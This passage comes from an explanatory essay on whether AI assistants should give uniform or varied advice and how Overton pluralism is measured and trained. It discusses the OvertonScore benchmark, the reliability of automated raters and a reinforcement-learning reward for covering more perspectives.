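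Consistency also means that everyone can be wrong at once. Suppose a million users ask a question with one right answer, and the evidence gives yes a 60% chance of being right. The table compares an assistant that always says yes with one that says yes 60% of the time:

| | Always says yes | Says yes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Users misled if yes is right | 0 | 400,000 |
| Users misled if no is right | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
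| Average number misled | 400,000 | 480,000 |

Random advice misleads 80,000 more people on average but never misleads everybody. That makes it a worse choice for most personal decisions, where one person's mistake doesn't add to the harm of another's. It might be worth using when shared mistakes do extra damage, for example if everyone trains for the same job or buys the same investment.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) argue that similar answers aren't a problem in themselves. Developers want post-training to make answers more accurate and less toxic, which also makes them less varied. *Narrowing the Horizon* warns instead that people may lose access to knowledge and perspectives because chatbots and search summaries are easier to use than the alternatives. A few companies could then influence which issues the public thinks about.

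Peter and colleagues asked 29 models for solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the prompt and collecting 50 answers to each. They sorted the keywords in the answers into 48 topics and measured how often each topic came up. The same approach could reveal narrow advice that a distributional score would miss. For example, an assistant could tell 60% of users to lend money and 40% not to, while giving all of them the same two considerations.

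The researchers who compare models with human distributions also do not present those distributions as the right target for advice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* calls its comparison a "diagnostic tool rather than a prescribed target" and leaves open what a model should do when people disagree. Santurkar and colleagues offer OpinionQA as a probe to help developers understand a model and help users report failures of representation, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They note that an exact match with US public opinion may not be desirable.

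### Presenting the range of views

Overton pluralism, in which one response sets out all the reasonable answers, partly avoids both problems. Every user who asks the same question can get the same response, and the response doesn't push them all towards one answer. It can also include figures for how common each view is, which researchers can check against a survey.

Post-training may already have moved models in this direction. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training seems to reduce diversity largely because it removes irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer responses. A longer response can cover points that a base model would spread over several samples. A model that gives much the same response each time may therefore still present several views in it. The STAR test couldn't show this because it required a single recommendation.

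Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, developed a score for this kind of response. If $W(x)$ is the set of distinct viewpoints on question $x$, and $C(x)$ is the set of those viewpoints that the response covers,

$$\text{coverage}(x)=\frac{|C(x)|}{|W(x)|}$$

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions, so a perfect model scores 1.

To find the viewpoints, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions by writing a short statement of their view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' responses represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as sharing one viewpoint. A response covered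 a viewpoint if the group holding it rated the response at least 4 on average.

One question was whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. The votes produced three groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give scores for two real responses and an ideal one. The weighted score counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many people hold it.

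| Response | Viewpoints covered | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini | Strict rules (49 people) | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | Regulation balanced with growth (3 people) | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Ideal response | Both of these, and no need for regulation (8 people) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach, which satisfied only the three people who already wanted one. Recommending a compromise between two views therefore does not replace presenting both views.

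Across all 60 questions, DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 0.417 and Google's Gemma 3 27B lowest at 0.351. DeepSeek V3 came last on the 15 political questions, where o4-mini came first, but it led on the other 45. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. All eight models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

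The viewpoints are uncertain because only about 60 people answered each question. If one of the three people who wanted balance had given a lower rating, Llama 4 Maverick's coverage could have dropped to zero. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between political neutrality and OvertonScore, which they interpret as a possible trade-off. But with at most eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about a third of the time.

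New human ratings for every model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. They gave it each participant's written statement and ratings of other responses. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. However, they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from human ratings.

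Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while participants ranked it seventh. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since this test used only the 15 political questions, but the automated score looks much less reliable than we would expect from the 0.88.

### Training a model to cover more views

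Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to present several views without being told to. They started with everyday situations and a list of perspectives on each, written by a language model and reviewed by people. They removed duplicates and had a model add perspectives until every situation had at least five.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to list perspectives and then summarise them. They then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. A response could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the perspectives on the reference list, 0.3 for making its perspectives distinct from one another and 0.2 for following the format. Each perspective in the response could match only one on the list, so a vague sentence couldn't earn credit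 for several.

When Fu and colleagues removed the small reward for distinctness, one model's responses kept getting longer during training, apparently because extra text made a match more likely. With the reward, the length stabilized.

On an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 after this training. Without the training, it scored 0.337 even when prompted for several views. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, also prompted for several views, scored 0.441. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated all these responses, so the scores aren't comparable with those based on human ratings.

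Fu and colleagues' reward leaves out validity, an important part of Overton pluralism. Validity, which Wu and Bodhwani pair with coverage, is the share of the views in a response that people actually support. If people support four views and a response presents those four plus six others, its coverage is 1 but its validity is only 0.4. The reward doesn't directly penalise the six unsupported views, as long as they differ from each other. The minimum of five perspectives may even encourage a model to invent disagreement where people mostly agree. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their data may favour the values of majority groups.

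### Reasonable views and forced choices

Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. In the OvertonScore, this depends on who takes part and how they vote. A view held by 1% of the public has a 55% chance of being absent among 60 participants, however good the arguments for it. Yet in the unweighted score, a view with three supporters counts as much as one with 49, and grouping by votes doesn't test whether either view is defensible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accordingly describe pluralism scores as specific to their context, not as universal truths.

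Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups which views they consider relevant or defensible and recording their disagreements. This would show whose judgement determined the list of views. Developers would still have to decide what to do with a view that one group considers reasonable and another considers hateful.

A model may also present fewer views to the people who would learn most from them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' responses with the claims people make in real discussions. It found that models covered fewer of these claims once a user had revealed their belief. That may be acceptable if the user wants advice based on their values, but not if they want to know what others think.

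A list of views also doesn't help a user who has to answer their brother tonight and has already heard the arguments. If the user insists on a recommendation, the model has to choose, which again raises the conflict between random and uniform advice. A sensible compromise is to ask about the circumstances, give the same recommendation when the relevant facts are the same, and mention that many people would choose differently. The model would still push users towards its choice, but they would know that others disagree.

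### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should first state the intended use, since a good result for survey simulation may mean little for advice. Wu and Bodhwani propose a reporting standard that covers most of the other details an evaluation should include. Researchers should name the objective, the reference population and the score they used, and explain how they sampled people, collected their judgements and obtained the model's answers. They should report results for groups with the number of respondents and a measure of uncertainty.

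Researchers should also break the results down by consensus level. In a useful report on the city's survey, they would explain that the model wrote percentages for adult residents, which they compared with a recent local poll. They would give the total variation distance from the poll for both the model's percentages and a flat guess, separately for questions with low, medium and high agreement. They would then give the same figures for each district, with the number of people polled there.
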